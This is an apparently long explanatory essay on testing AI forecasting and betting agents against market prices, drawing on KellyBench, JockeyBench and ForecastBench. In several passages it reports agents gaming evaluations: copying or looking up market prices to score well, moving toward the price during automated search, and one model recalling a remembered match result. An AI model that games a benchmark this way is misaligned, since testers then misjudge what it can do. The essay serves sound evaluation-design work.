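| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | +0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | +0.016 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | +0.054 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | +0.068 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | +0.080 |

The returns are changes in the bankroll over the season, not profit per pound staked, so they depend heavily on how much each agent bet. GPT-5.4 placed 115 bets per run on average. That many random bets, each 4% of the bankroll, would have staked 4.6 times the bankroll and lost about 5% of the money staked, or 23% of the bankroll. GPT-5.4 lost only 7.9%, but in one of its runs it preserved its bankroll mainly by barely betting. In that run, the agent measured its own log loss at 0.974, against 0.971 for the market, concluded that it had no advantage,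 and bet pennies on 60% of matchdays. This was a sensible decision, but it improved the return without making the forecasts more accurate.

A single bet could also determine whether a season ended in profit. GPT-5.4's best run made £75 on a starting bankroll of £220. One bet in that run, £8.64 at odds of 10.0 on a match between Arsenal and Aston Villa, made a profit of about £78. Claude Opus 4.6 lost money on average, but when Grady and colleagues resampled its daily results to simulate 50,000 seasons, about 33% ended in profit. A tester who judged the model by one season's return could therefore mistake it for a profitable one.

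The log loss column supports the same conclusion about the weaker models, but it is less conclusive about the top two. It covers only the matches that an agent bet on, and it uses the market's implied probabilities. If those still include the margin, the market's log loss looks about 0.05 better than it should, which is more than the gap between the market and either GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6. A comparison on every match, using market probabilities with the margin removed, would be more informative.

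### Unused data and misleading backtests

Almost every run used simpler team-level features and ignored the much better data available in the player statistics. Experts from quantitative betting funds wrote 45 criteria for a good strategy, such as whether the agent tracks changes in a team's ability. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the AI models on these criteria, with 26.5% of the available points.

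Newly promoted teams caused problems in 22 of the 25 runs. Luton Town had not played in the top division since 1992, so the league data contained no Luton matches. In one GLM-5 run, the agent noticed this and stopped betting on Luton, but it kept betting on Burnley and Sheffield United, which had also been promoted.

Several agents also failed to carry out their own plans. In seven runs the agent wrote code for Kelly staking but never used it. Kimi K2.5 once put 98% of its remaining bankroll on a match between Burnley and Luton because of a malformed command. Losses like these are weak evidence about the quality of the forecasts, which is a good reason to score the forecasts separately.

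Most of the agents ran a backtest before the season, and many of these tests were far too optimistic. One Claude run reported a backtest return of 9,858% because information from the test had leaked into the model. It returned 21.5% in the actual season, the best result of any Claude run, largely because of cautious staking. Such leakage affected the tests or forecasts in seven of the 25 runs. A tester who relied on the agents' own backtests would have approved several models that later lost money at the closing odds.

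Grady and colleagues argue that much better results were possible with the same data. When three Claude runs received the experts' criteria in advance, their average loss fell to 0.7%. A person with two years' experience building football models had a week for the task and made 5.1%. Both figures are weak evidence. The person placed only 39 bets and, by their own model, had a 38% chance of losing money. The Dixon–Coles statistical model, from 1997, lost 15.4% but still did better than three of the five AI models.

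### Horse races with the odds hidden

Newer models forecast better than a strong statistical baseline, but they still lost money. *JockeyBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 29 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 324 Japanese horse races from January and February 2024. Both JockeyBench and KellyBench replay past events, but neither team found signs that agents were using remembered results.

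Each agent wrote a program that estimated each horse's probability of winning a race. The program could use data such as a horse's past finishes, its workouts and its jockey's record, but not odds, popularity or expert ratings. The agent paid a notional fee for each piece of data. The program's forecasts were sealed the evening before each day's races, and the agent could revise the program after seeing the results. Each model completed five runs of ten race days.

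The score is the log gain, which measures how much better a forecast is than giving every horse an equal chance. In a 14-horse race, an equal chance is 7.1%, so a model that gave the winner 10% would have a log gain of ln(0.10 ÷ 0.071), or about 0.34. The benchmark first mixes a small equal-chance component into every forecast, which lowers this to 0.33. A forecast of equal chances scores zero. A model's lead over the market price is its log gain minus the market's.

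| Forecast | Log gain | Top pick won |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chances | 0 | 7.1% |
| Statistical model with 18 features, trained on 20,730 races | 0.462 | 25.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.523 | 30.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.525 | 28.5% |
| Statistical model with broader features, trained on 20,730 races | 0.608 | 30.9% |
| Expert forecast from the evening before | 0.679 | 31.8% |
| Last odds snapshot before the race | 0.700 | 31.8% |
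| Closing market | 0.757 | 34.0% |

GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest log gain of the 29 models, but it still scored 0.232 below the closing price. In a typical 14-horse race, that is roughly equivalent to giving the winner a 12% chance when the closing price gave it 15%. By the growth identity, a bettor who spread a bankroll over every horse according to GPT-6.1 Sol's forecasts, at closing odds with no takeout, would lose about 21% of it per race and have about a tenth left after ten races.

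Xie and colleagues also calculated what the agents would have won or lost at the official payouts, after a takeout of about 20%. Under a cautious version of Kelly staking, with at most 1% of the bankroll on any bet, all 29 models lost money on average. Average losses ranged from 3.2% for GPT-6 Astra to 67.5%. Of the 145 runs, 13 ended in profit.

These returns are a poor guide to which model forecasts best. A flat stake on GPT-6 Astra's top pick in every race lost 7.8% of the money staked, while the same bet on the closing favourite lost 19.4%, even though GPT-6 Astra's log gain was far lower than the market's. The standard error of the return over 324 bets at these odds is about 8 percentage points, so luck could explain the difference in returns. MiMo-V2.6-Pro had the smallest loss, 6.9%, but its log gain was only 0.338. Xie and colleagues therefore rank the models by forecast quality.

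### Improvement over an earlier version

Xie and colleagues kept a frozen copy of each agent's first program and ran it on all 324 races alongside the version the agent kept revising. Because the races were the same, the difference in log gain between the two versions isolates the effect of the revisions.

Revision did not significantly improve or worsen the results of any of the top nine models, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol never changed their first programs. Among the other 20 models, seven improved significantly and three got significantly worse. Most of the improvements came from correcting overconfidence. In one run, Kimi K3's first program gave its top picks an average chance of 53.9%. The agent cut this to 29.3% without changing any of the picks, and the log gain rose from 0.093 to 0.383.

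The declines came from reacting to bad or insufficient evidence. GPT-5.6 Terra tested whether a horse's recent form was useful, but it used the oldest races in the archive, where almost no horse had recorded form. It concluded that form was worthless and dropped it, and its log gain fell from 0.333 to 0.187. Other agents rewrote their programs after each day's 24 to 36 races, which are too few to tell a flaw in a program from bad luck.

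An automated research loop usually measures progress against its own starting point, which would have produced a misleading ranking here. MiMo-V2.5-Pro improved the most of any model, beating its frozen copy by 0.367, but its final log gain was only 0.179. GPT-6 Astra's improvement was zero, but it finished at 0.523. MiMo-V2.5-Pro had a lot of room to improve because its first program scored about −0.19, worse than giving every horse an equal chance.

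### What a weaker baseline would have hidden

A frozen first attempt is easy to beat, so a careful tester might use a conventional statistical model instead. The 18-feature model seems a demanding benchmark because it was trained on 20,730 races, many more than the agents could read. Six of the 29 AI models beat it. On that evidence alone, the tester could reasonably report that AI agents now build better racing models than a standard method trained on a large archive.

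That claim would be true but would leave out how weak the standard model was. GPT-6.1 Sol closed only 0.063 of the 0.295 gap between the 18-feature model and the closing market, about a fifth. Comparing with the market price shows this because the price doesn't depend on the tester's choice of features or method.

More data barely changed the 18-feature model's log gain, which was already 0.461 with 1,000 races. Richer features, such as averages over each horse's last one, three and five starts, helped much more. With these and a more flexible method, the log gain reached 0.608 on the full archive, well above every agent's. A tester who used this second model as the benchmark would have reached the opposite verdict on the agents. The closing market beat both statistical models by a wide margin, so the choice between them matters much less when agents are judged against the price.

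### Why apparent bargains are often mistakes

A model can be well calibrated over all matches and still be badly overconfident about the ones it bets on. Suppose 300 tennis players each have a true 50% chance of winning, and a bookmaker offers odds of 1.90 on every one. The model gives 100 of them a 40% chance, 100 a 50% chance and 100 a 60% chance, so its average forecast is right. But it bets only on the players it rates at 60%, because only those bets are profitable according to its forecasts. The forecasts imply a 14% profit, but the bets lose 5% on average because the model overestimated the chances of every player it bet on.

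In reality the price contains errors too, so some apparent bargains are real. How many depends on how accurate the model is compared with the price. If the errors of both are unbiased and independent, and the model's are twice as large on average, the best estimate is a weighted average of the two forecasts. The weights are inversely proportional to the squared errors, so the model gets one fifth. With a price of 50% and a model forecast of 60%, the best estimate is 52%. Four fifths of the apparent advantage is therefore model error, and a bet at decimal odds of 1.90 loses money on average.

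A less accurate model can still make a profit, as Hubáček found. If the model gives the player a 70% chance of winning, the best estimate is 54%, which is enough for a small expected profit at odds of 1.90. But this assumes the model's errors are well behaved, and large disagreements with the odds often come from blunders that break that assumption. On the opening night in KellyBench, a model built by Claude Opus 4.6 gave newly promoted Burnley a 40.1% chance of beating Manchester City, the reigning champions, while the odds of 8.0 implied 12.5%. The program calculated an expected profit of 220% and put £17 of its £220 on Burnley, plus £11 on two other bets on the match, and all three lost.

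The horse-racing forecasts provide much stronger evidence, because the agents couldn't see the odds. The researchers' staking rule picked out the bets that looked profitable. In a side experiment, nine of the models forecast each race directly instead of writing a program, and seven of them had a lower log gain that way. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash forecast directly, the probabilities it gave its top picks were too low overall.

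| DeepSeek-V4-Flash's top picks | Average forecast | Actually won |
|---|---|---|
| All races | 17.9% | 22.1% |
| Races where the staking rule placed a bet | 17.5% | 7.2% |

All nine models overestimated their chances of winning the selected bets, whether they forecast directly or through a program. The size of the stakes didn't cause the losses. GLM-5.3-Flash lost 56% of the money it staked on its direct forecasts and would have lost 55% with equal stakes.

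Better staking can't fix this, because Kelly staking puts the most money on the largest apparent advantages, which are the most likely to contain a large error. A bettor can instead move the model's probabilities towards the price before choosing bets, as Benter did. For a tester, it is safest to score the model on every event in the sample, because scoring only the events it bet on, as in KellyBench's log loss comparison, will usually make the model look worse than it is.

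### The agents' missing information

The market may have had more information than the KellyBench agents. Its closing odds may reflect team lineups and late injuries that the agents never saw, and the agents also had no tracking data or detailed records of set pieces, such as corners and free kicks. Grady and colleagues accept this but say the agents barely used the data they did have. A lack of information can excuse the agents for not beating the market's log loss, but not for doing worse, because they could see the closing odds and could have matched the market by copying them.

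The objection is stronger for the horse races, where the agents couldn't see the odds. The other forecasts for the same races help show how much of GPT-6.1 Sol's 0.232 deficit might be due to the missing information.

| Step | Change in log gain | Likely reasons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol to the broader statistical model | 0.083 | More races to learn from, more features |
| Broader statistical model to the last odds snapshot | 0.092 | Expert judgement, information outside the data, better use of the data |
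| Last odds snapshot to the closing market | 0.057 | Late bets |

The broader statistical model used no odds or expert ratings, so a better program could in principle have closed about a third of the gap with the kind of facts the agents had. But the agents couldn't have learned from 20,730 races, because their allowance for building the first program would have covered at most about 640 race cards for 14-horse fields. With 1,000 races, the broader model's log gain was 0.535, hardly better than the best agents'. Much of that third of the gap therefore reflects the limits on data, and the best agents seem to have used their allowance well.

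About a quarter of the gap comes from bets placed after the final odds snapshot, which no forecast made the evening before could include. But late information can't explain the whole gap, because an expert forecast from the evening before was already 0.154 ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol. The experts had ratings and judgements that the agents never saw, so that lead doesn't show how much better the agents could have done.

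A tester who wants to know whether the agent is a good researcher should compare it with a person or a method that has the same data and the same time. The price is the right comparison for deciding whether to rely on the finished model, because an inaccurate forecast is no more useful when missing information explains the error. An agent that trails the price with less information may still be a skilled forecaster, and one that beat the price with less information would be more impressive than its lead suggests.

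## What happens when the agent can see the price

The horse-racing agents never saw the odds, but many agents will be able to see the market price that a tester judges them against. Such an agent can match the market's accuracy by copying the price, and a tester who looks only at accuracy will think it a very good forecaster.

An agent can do three things with a visible price. Suppose the market gives a tennis player a 70% chance.

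- **Copy it.** The agent forecasts 70%, and its lead over the price is exactly zero.
- **Recalibrate it.** If players priced at 70% have won 72% of the time in past seasons, the agent forecasts 72% for all of them. This earns a small lead, 0.0004 in expected Brier score.
- **Add information to it.** The agent knows something about this match that the market has missed, so it forecasts 75% here and 66% for another player at the same price.

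Only added information shows skill at forecasting tennis.

### Horse races with the odds visible

Xie and colleagues ran a separate version of JockeyBench in which the agents could see the odds. They preregistered it, committing to the design and analysis in advance. Every race card included the last odds snapshot before the race, while the races, the fees for data and the agents' objective stayed the same. Four models took part in the preregistered comparison, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was added later. The table gives each model's average log gain over three runs.

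| Forecast | Odds hidden | Odds visible |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.520 | 0.703 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.467 | 0.712 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.410 | 0.710 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.233 | 0.713 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.223 | 0.701 |
| Gap between best and worst | 0.297 | 0.012 |
| Odds snapshot alone | – | 0.700 |

All five models scored close to the market when they could see the odds. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored highest, although it had been second worst without the odds. The scores in the right-hand column are therefore almost useless for judging which model is better at analysing horse races, which is why JockeyBench normally hides the odds. None of the revisable programs used the horses' past form, and the agents' top pick was the favourite in at least 98% of races.

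Four of the five models beat the snapshot by between 0.003 and 0.013, but none of the five significantly beat the price after Xie and colleagues recalibrated it. They adjusted the odds with a single parameter, fitted on races from 2023, and that correction alone gained 0.010. Without this check, a tester might report the models' leads as small but real. The researchers added it after the preregistered analysis, so the results could have influenced them. But the comparison is a natural one, and the parameter came from earlier races.

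When GPT-6 Astra could see the odds, its forecasts improved but its betting returns got worse. A flat stake on its top picks lost 5.0% with the odds hidden and 22.9% with them visible. Returns over 324 races are noisy, but an agent that agrees with the market should expect to lose roughly the 20% takeout.

An important limitation of the experiment is that agents paid a fee for every piece of data except the odds, and they stopped buying data once they could see the odds. They may have been able to improve on the odds but judged that the improvement wasn't worth the fees. In another version, which removed the fees, offered more data and made profit the objective, the agents scored 0.011 above the recalibrated price. That lead was not significant, though 324 races may be too few to detect a lead that small.

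### ForecastBench's market questions

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, routinely gives many of its entrants the price. It releases 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half are dataset questions, such as whether a measure of expected inflation will rise, and a program generates these from statistical series. The other half are market questions from Manifold, Polymarket, Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Metaculus and RAND pool people's forecasts instead of running a market, but ForecastBench treats the pooled probability as a price.

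*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, 2025) describes two leaderboards. Models on the Baseline leaderboard work without tools and don't receive the price. Entrants on the Tournament leaderboard may use any method, and the Institute's own models there receive the price in their prompts. That price is typically ten days old by the time forecasts are due.

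Entrants answer different questions in different months, so the benchmark has to adjust for difficulty. For each question, the Tournament leaderboard subtracts the market price's Brier score from the entrant's. If the price was 80%, the entrant forecast 90% and the event happened, the adjusted score is 0.01 − 0.04 = −0.03. A negative score means the entrant's forecast was more accurate than the price. The adjustment uses the price on the day forecasts are due, which is more recent than the one in the prompt.

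The Institute found in 2025 that some models were copying the market prices they were given. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the supplied prices. It gave exactly the supplied price on 26 of 122 questions, and the median difference between forecast and price was half a percentage point. This was enough to make it the best language model on market questions, ahead of several newer ones. Bastani and colleagues call copying a shortcut that "reveals little about underlying capabilities". They also point out that looking up the current price would be a better shortcut.

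### The copier line

If copying can win, a leaderboard should state what score it earns. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions, worked this out from ForecastBench's public code and data. The leaderboard converts adjusted scores into a Brier Index, on which 100 is perfect:

index = 100 × (1 − √(*A* + *C*))

*A* is the adjusted score. *C* is the average Brier score of the due-date price over all market questions, which was 0.0769 on 11 August 2026. The supplied price is older and its Brier score is about 0.0076 worse, so an entrant that repeats it gets 100 × (1 − √0.0845), or 70.93.

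| Forecaster | Lead over the due-date price | Brier Index |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | −0.173 | 50 |
| Supplied price, repeated | −0.008 | 70.93 |
| Due-date price, repeated | 0 | 72.26 |
| Median of the superforecasters | +0.017 | 75.6 |
| Cassi, the top AI system | +0.022 | 76.6 |

Copying the market price would have scored 70.93, and 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored no higher. The Institute ran its own models on the same questions, and their median score was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Even with the price, these models scored slightly lower than they would have by copying it, because they adjusted it.

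Dominus also tested 527 sets of forecasts individually. After a correction for running so many tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. The test used the adjusted score, which compares each entry with the due-date price, and that price is newer than the one the entry was shown. An entry that simply repeated the price it was shown would trail by 0.008 and, with enough questions, would count among the 442. Dominus therefore isn't quite right to describe all 442 as worse than the price they were shown. A few entries may also have beaten that price without counting as significantly better in the test.

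Two forecasters came close to a significant lead. Without the correction, the *p*-value is 0.004 for Cassi's system and 0.017 for the superforecasters. Dominus argues that these two need no correction because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That is true of the superforecasters, who were ForecastBench's human benchmark from the start, but the Institute singled out Cassi for its high position on the same leaderboard. A fair test of Cassi would use only questions that resolved after the Institute named it.

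The Forecasting Research Institute's own documents support the premises of this analysis. Bastani and colleagues describe the same supplied price and the same adjustment for difficulty. The Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* confirms that converting Brier scores into the index leaves the rankings unchanged. The line at 70.93 and the count of 442 are Dominus's own calculations, though the same formula reproduces the superforecasters' published score of 75.6.

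The copier line and everyone's index both move over time. The superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts dated from 2024 and their lead over the price had not changed. It fell because *C* rose by 37% as harder questions resolved. A tester should therefore report the lead itself rather than an index whose zero point moves.

### Equal to superforecasters or better than the price

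Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. Cassi's system had also become the first named AI system to overtake them on market questions. It breaks a question into parts, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several models.

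Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected a week later. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes three main complaints:

- The human forecasts come from a single round in July 2024, in which superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated. Normally they discuss questions in teams and revise their forecasts.
- Some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really about looking up data.
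- The Institute didn't examine whether the leading systems forecast independently or just combine market prices.

The Institute had already conceded part of the first complaint. It warned in its announcement that the comparison with 2024 grows less reliable over time and that the results are more consistent with parity than with outperformance. It also plans a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026.

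Comparing Cassi's score with the copier line helps address the complaint about market prices. Cassi scored 76.6, well above what a system would earn by repeating either the supplied price or the due-date price, so simple copying doesn't explain the score. Luck or a subtler form of copying might. Some ForecastBench prices come from small markets, and a system could improve on them by finding the same question on a larger market and copying the price there.

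A tester needs to know whether an AI system beats the market price, but the argument over parity is about whether it matches the superforecasters. The Institute tests whether the system and the superforecasters differ in accuracy. For Cassi the *p*-value was 0.41, so the data are consistent with equal accuracy but also with moderate differences. On market questions, the 95% interval for the superforecasters' lead over the due-date price runs from 0.002 to 0.035, so an AI system could be well behind the superforecasters and still be hard to distinguish from them. Even true parity on the overall score would not show whether a system beats the price, because half of that score comes from dataset questions, which have no market price.

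A system can also match the market's accuracy by copying the price, without adding any information of its own. Good Judgment summarises a Financial Times test in which an AI system forecast Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions as accurately as the market did. In its reasoning for one meeting, the system wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers".

Profits are another kind of evidence that AI systems can beat the price. Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the July 2026 Astral Codex Ten post that prompted the Institute's announcement, reports a founder's claim that an AI system turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. If the claim is accurate, the system identified many wrong prices. It may still be less accurate than the market overall, since Hubáček's simulations showed that a less accurate forecaster can make money.

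### Three ways to design the test

To deal with agents copying the market price, a tester can hide the price, show it and score only the model's improvement over it, or measure what the model adds when combined with it.

If the price stays hidden, the agent can't copy it, so the forecasts reflect the agent's own modelling. Differences between agents also remain visible, as they did in the main JockeyBench experiment. But a model built this way will usually be less accurate than the price, and one can't tell from the size of the gap whether the model captures any information missing from the price.

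If an agent can see the market price, scoring only its lead over that price can still reward copying. A copier gets exactly zero, which is a good score when honest models get −0.2. An automated research loop that starts with an honest model will improve its score by moving towards the price, and can then improve it a little more by recalibrating. The agents in JockeyBench ended up in that position.

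Scoring agents by their lead over the price also leaves their ranking unchanged if they all answer the same questions, because the tester subtracts the same number from every score. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from the forecasting developer Vaticinus Research, illustrates this with ForecastBench's July 2024 round. The price had a Brier score of 0.069, better than all 130 model configurations. Of the top 15 configurations, 14 had received the price in their prompts, including the best, a version of GPT-4o that scored 0.100. The same 15 stay at the top, in the same order, when ranked by lead.

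### Giving the model a weight

Measuring what the model adds is the approach that Benter took in Hong Kong. He combined his model with the odds, and let past races determine how much each should count. If *m* is the model's probability for an outcome and *q* is the market's, the combined probability is proportional to

*m*ᵃ × *q*ᵇ

The results for all outcomes are then scaled to add up to one. The exponents *a* and *b* are the values that give the lowest log loss on past events. If *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, the best forecast is the price itself. If *a* is 0 and *b* is some other number, the price needs recalibrating but the model adds nothing. If *a* is clearly above zero, the model contains information that the price lacks.

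A model with no lead can still receive a weight. Suppose a market gives each of 400 tennis players a 60% chance of winning, while a model that never saw the price gives half of them 70% and the other half 50%.

| | Price | Model | Actually won | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 players the model prefers | 60% | 70% | 130 (65%) | 65% |
| 200 players the model doubts | 60% | 50% | 110 (55%) | 55% |
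| Brier score | 0.2400 | 0.2400 | | 0.2375 |

The model and the price have the same Brier score, so the model's lead is zero, as it would be if the model had copied the price. But the model can tell stronger players from weaker ones when their market prices are equal. Its only fault is that its probabilities are too extreme. Averaging the two forecasts corrects this and gives a Brier score 0.0025 better than the price's. Benter's formula gives almost the same result, with both exponents at about 0.49.

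The tester must also check that the weight isn't due to chance. In a simple average, the model's weight here is 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.24, so the 95% interval runs from 0.02 to 0.98 and only just excludes zero. If one more of the preferred players had lost and one more of the doubted players had won, the weight would be 0.45 and no longer significant. The improvement of 0.0025 is also slightly overstated, because the same matches determined the weight. A sound test would fit the weight on one set of matches and score the combination on another.

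*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) applied this kind of test to an AI system that searches the news and combines several forecasts. The questions came from 322 well-traded markets on politics, economics and technology, each at five dates. The system's Brier score was 0.126, worse than the price's 0.111. The best combination gave the system a weight of 0.33 (95% interval 0.12 to 0.47) and the price 0.67, and scored 0.106. A tester who checked only whether the system beat the price would have rejected it, even though combining the two gave better forecasts than the price alone.

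The interval around this result may be too narrow, because five questions about the same market aren't independent. Part of the gain could also come from recalibration. The combination used the raw price, which may not have been extreme enough, and Alur and colleagues deliberately push their system's probabilities towards 0 and 100%. Comparing the combination with a recalibrated price would show how much of the gain comes from recalibration. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) also found that combining a model with the price improved forecasts, in markets on whether particular words will be said.

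Other models add much less. The Vaticinus preprint measured how much a forecast improves the fit to results beyond the market price alone. Across 25 rounds of ForecastBench, models from 2023 to 2026 added only about 0.001 in log-likelihood per question, and newer models added no more than older ones. Superforecasters added about 0.09, but that figure comes from a single round in which each answered about 28 market questions on average. On the 56 questions where both groups could be scored, the gap was 0.087, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.177.

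The contrast with Alur and colleagues' system probably reflects differences in information more than in reasoning ability. Most of the models in the preprint had no live news search, so they could add little to a price set by traders who read the news every day. Systems from outside teams, many of which do search, added 0.004 on average, but that figure depends heavily on one good round.

Gains this small are easy to overstate because adding any extra forecast to the equation, even random numbers, improves the fit by about 1/(2*N*) on average, where *N* is the number of questions. That is 0.002 with 250 questions and 0.01 with 50, more than the models' real contribution. The preprint subtracts this amount. Without that correction, the models seemed to add nearly four times as much.

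Measuring the weight works best if the model has never seen the price. When an agent copies the price, the model's forecasts and the price are nearly identical, so the data can't determine how to divide the weight between them. In the preprint, ranking configurations by their weight gave very different orders on two random halves of the questions, with an average correlation of 0.22, compared with 0.87 for ranking by Brier score.

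The tester should therefore hide the price from an automated research loop during the search and let the loop improve its model against past results. Afterwards, the tester uses part of a holdout to fit the weights for combining the model with the price, and the rest to compare the combination with a recalibrated price. The model's own lead over the price is also worth reporting, because a model intended for questions with no market has to be accurate by itself, whereas one used alongside the price only has to improve the combination.

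### How the price leaks back

Removing the price from the prompt doesn't hide it from an agent that can search the web. Bastani and colleagues warn that more capable models may look for relevant markets without being told to. The Financial Times system consulted markets and listed Polymarket and a tracker of interest-rate futures among its sources.

Alur and colleagues blocked the websites of the largest prediction markets. On 76 ForecastBench market questions, their system had a Brier score of 0.085 without the price and 0.075 with it, while the price alone scored 0.096. Blocking a few sites still lets some prices through, because news articles quote election odds and match previews quote bookmakers. If an agent needs the news, it is safer to give it a saved collection of articles from which the tester has removed odds and market probabilities.

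The agent's own data can also contain prices. Public tables of football results often include columns of bookmakers' odds, and an agent looking for useful features will quickly discover how well the odds predict results. Popularity rankings and expert ratings can contain much of the same information.

An agent can even work out the price from its score on a single match. Suppose it forecasts 60%, the player wins, and the tester reports a log loss lead of −0.154. The lead is ln(0.6/*q*), where *q* is the price, so *q* must have been 70%. Reporting only the average lead over many matches prevents this.

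A tester might first check for a leaked price by measuring how closely the forecasts follow it. One anonymous entry near the top of ForecastBench was within half a percentage point of the market price on 67% of questions. But half of the benchmark's market questions have prices within five points of 0 or 100%, where any sensible forecaster will land close to the price. Agreement is more suspicious on questions priced between 20% and 80%. Dominus also cautions that resemblance doesn't show how a forecast was made. A more direct test is to run the agent again with every known source of prices removed. If its forecasts move away from the market and become less accurate, it was probably relying on the price.

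## Timing: later prices and results known in advance

Hiding the price stops an agent from copying it, but the comparison can still be unfair if the forecast and the price come from different times. A price recorded a day after the forecast may reflect news that the agent couldn't have had. In a test on past matches, the agent may have the advantage instead, because it may already know who won.

### The order of events

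Suppose a football match kicks off at 15:00 on a Saturday, and an agent forecasts it the day before.

| Moment | Time | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence cutoff | Friday 15:00 | The agent may use only information published by this time |
| Forecast | Friday 15:10 | The tester records the agent's probabilities, which can no longer change |
| Price snapshot | Friday 15:10 | The tester records the market price |
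| Close | Saturday 15:00 | The match starts and pre-match betting ends |
| Result | Saturday 16:55 | The match ends |

The comparison is fair if the price snapshot and the evidence cutoff fall at about the same time, before the match. Any other timing favors either the market or the agent.

| Departure | Example | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Price later than the forecast | Friday's forecast against Saturday's closing line | Market |
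| Price earlier than the forecast | Saturday's forecast against Friday's price | Agent |
| Old evidence | The agent's data feed runs two days behind | Market |
| Price from after the start | A wrong clock gives the tester half-time odds | Market, heavily |
| Evidence from after the cutoff | The agent reads a page that someone updated on Saturday morning | Agent |
| Result already known | The agent forecasts a match from 2023 | Agent, heavily |

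A comparison with a later price is still useful if the model wins. A model that beats Saturday's closing line with Friday's information has passed a harder test than necessary. If it loses, it may be a poor forecaster, or it may only have missed a day of news. The tester can distinguish these explanations by recording the price both at the time of the forecast and at the close. ForecastBench has a mild version of the problem, since it supplies one price and scores against a newer one.

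### How much a later price gains

The tester can estimate the market's advantage from the prices alone. If the later price is right on average, its expected Brier score beats the earlier price's by the average squared change between them:

expected gain = average of (later price − earlier price)²

A change of 2 percentage points is worth 0.0004, 5 points 0.0025, and 10 points 0.01. The estimate will be too high if bettors overreact, as Moskowitz found in American sports, because part of the change then adds no accuracy.

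In Japanese horse racing, closing odds are much better forecasts than odds from the evening before. On the JockeyBench races, Xie and colleagues measured a log gain of 0.679 for expert odds from the evening before (when the agents also made their forecasts), 0.700 for the last odds snapshot, and 0.757 for the closing odds. Nearly three quarters of the improvement from evening to close came after the last snapshot.

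That final step of 0.057 means that a winner with a 15% chance at the close typically had about a 14.2% chance in the snapshot. The step is also slightly larger than the gap between GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, which ranked first and third among the 29 models. The snapshot's weak calibration explains only a little of the step, since the recalibrated snapshot is still 0.047 behind the raw closing odds.

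The choice between these two prices can change whether a model appears to beat the market. The five models that could see the snapshot scored slightly above it, but the same forecasts trailed the closing odds by 0.04 to 0.06. Xie and colleagues calculate that someone who bet on these forecasts with full Kelly staking, at closing odds and with no takeout, would lose about 5% of their bankroll per race. An agent could have matched the snapshot, but it could not have copied the closing odds before betting ended. The closing odds show how much information late bettors added.

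Football prices probably improve less in the last day before a match. *LLM-SoccerArena* had seven language models forecast every match of the 2026 World Cup at several times. When the models could search the web, their average Brier score improved by only 0.0021 between 24 hours and 2 hours before kick-off. But bettors may use late news better than the models did. Both forecasts also came before the biggest scheduled late news, the line-ups, which teams usually announce little more than an hour before the start. A missing striker might cut a team's chances from 60% to 55%, and only a price from the last hour would reflect that.

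### Wrong clocks and slow feeds

Even a careful timetable fails if the timestamps are wrong. Suppose a fixture list gives kick-off as 20:00 British Summer Time, but the odds feed uses UTC, in which the match starts at 19:00. A tester who looks up the last price before 20:00 in the feed will get one from an hour after kick-off. If the home team has taken the lead by then, its price may have risen from 50% to 80%, and if it goes on to win, the market's log loss falls from 0.69 to 0.22. The opposite error would do far less damage, because the price would come from an hour before the match.

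Delayed kick-offs cause a smaller error in the agent's favour. If a storm delays a match by 40 minutes and the tester takes the price at the scheduled time, that price does not reflect the last 40 minutes of news before play starts. Slow odds feeds and the outdated quotes that inflate closing line value have the same effect.

*LLM-SoccerArena* guards against most of these errors. It matches each closing snapshot to the fixture by team names and by kick-off time to within a minute. For each bookmaker, it stores the time of the snapshot and the time the odds were last updated, because a snapshot from the final second can contain odds that are hours old. It also stores when each forecast was due and when the request went out. In three of the 104 matches, forecasts due 24 hours before kick-off missed that time by more than 90 minutes, so the researchers repeated a key comparison without those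 matches.

The agent's data also need to be dated by when they became public, because a record's date usually shows when the event happened. Xie and colleagues stamped every racing record with its historical release time, so each day's results became available to the agents at 20:30, half an hour before the cutoff for the next day's races. They also took the jockeys from the declarations for each race instead of a later master list, which could include corrections that nobody had seen when the forecast was due. Similar corrections to hospital counts made the COVID-19 forecasts that Bracher and Funk re-analysed look better than they were.

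### Results the model remembers

Language models are trained on text that includes match reports. Grady and colleagues tested their agents on the 2023–24 Premier League season, which ended before the training cutoff of every model in the test. For the opening match, GPT-5.4 wrote that it knew Burnley had lost 3–0 to Manchester City, and that this suggested betting on City and on many goals. It then decided that it had to rely on a forecasting model and followed its program's recommendations.

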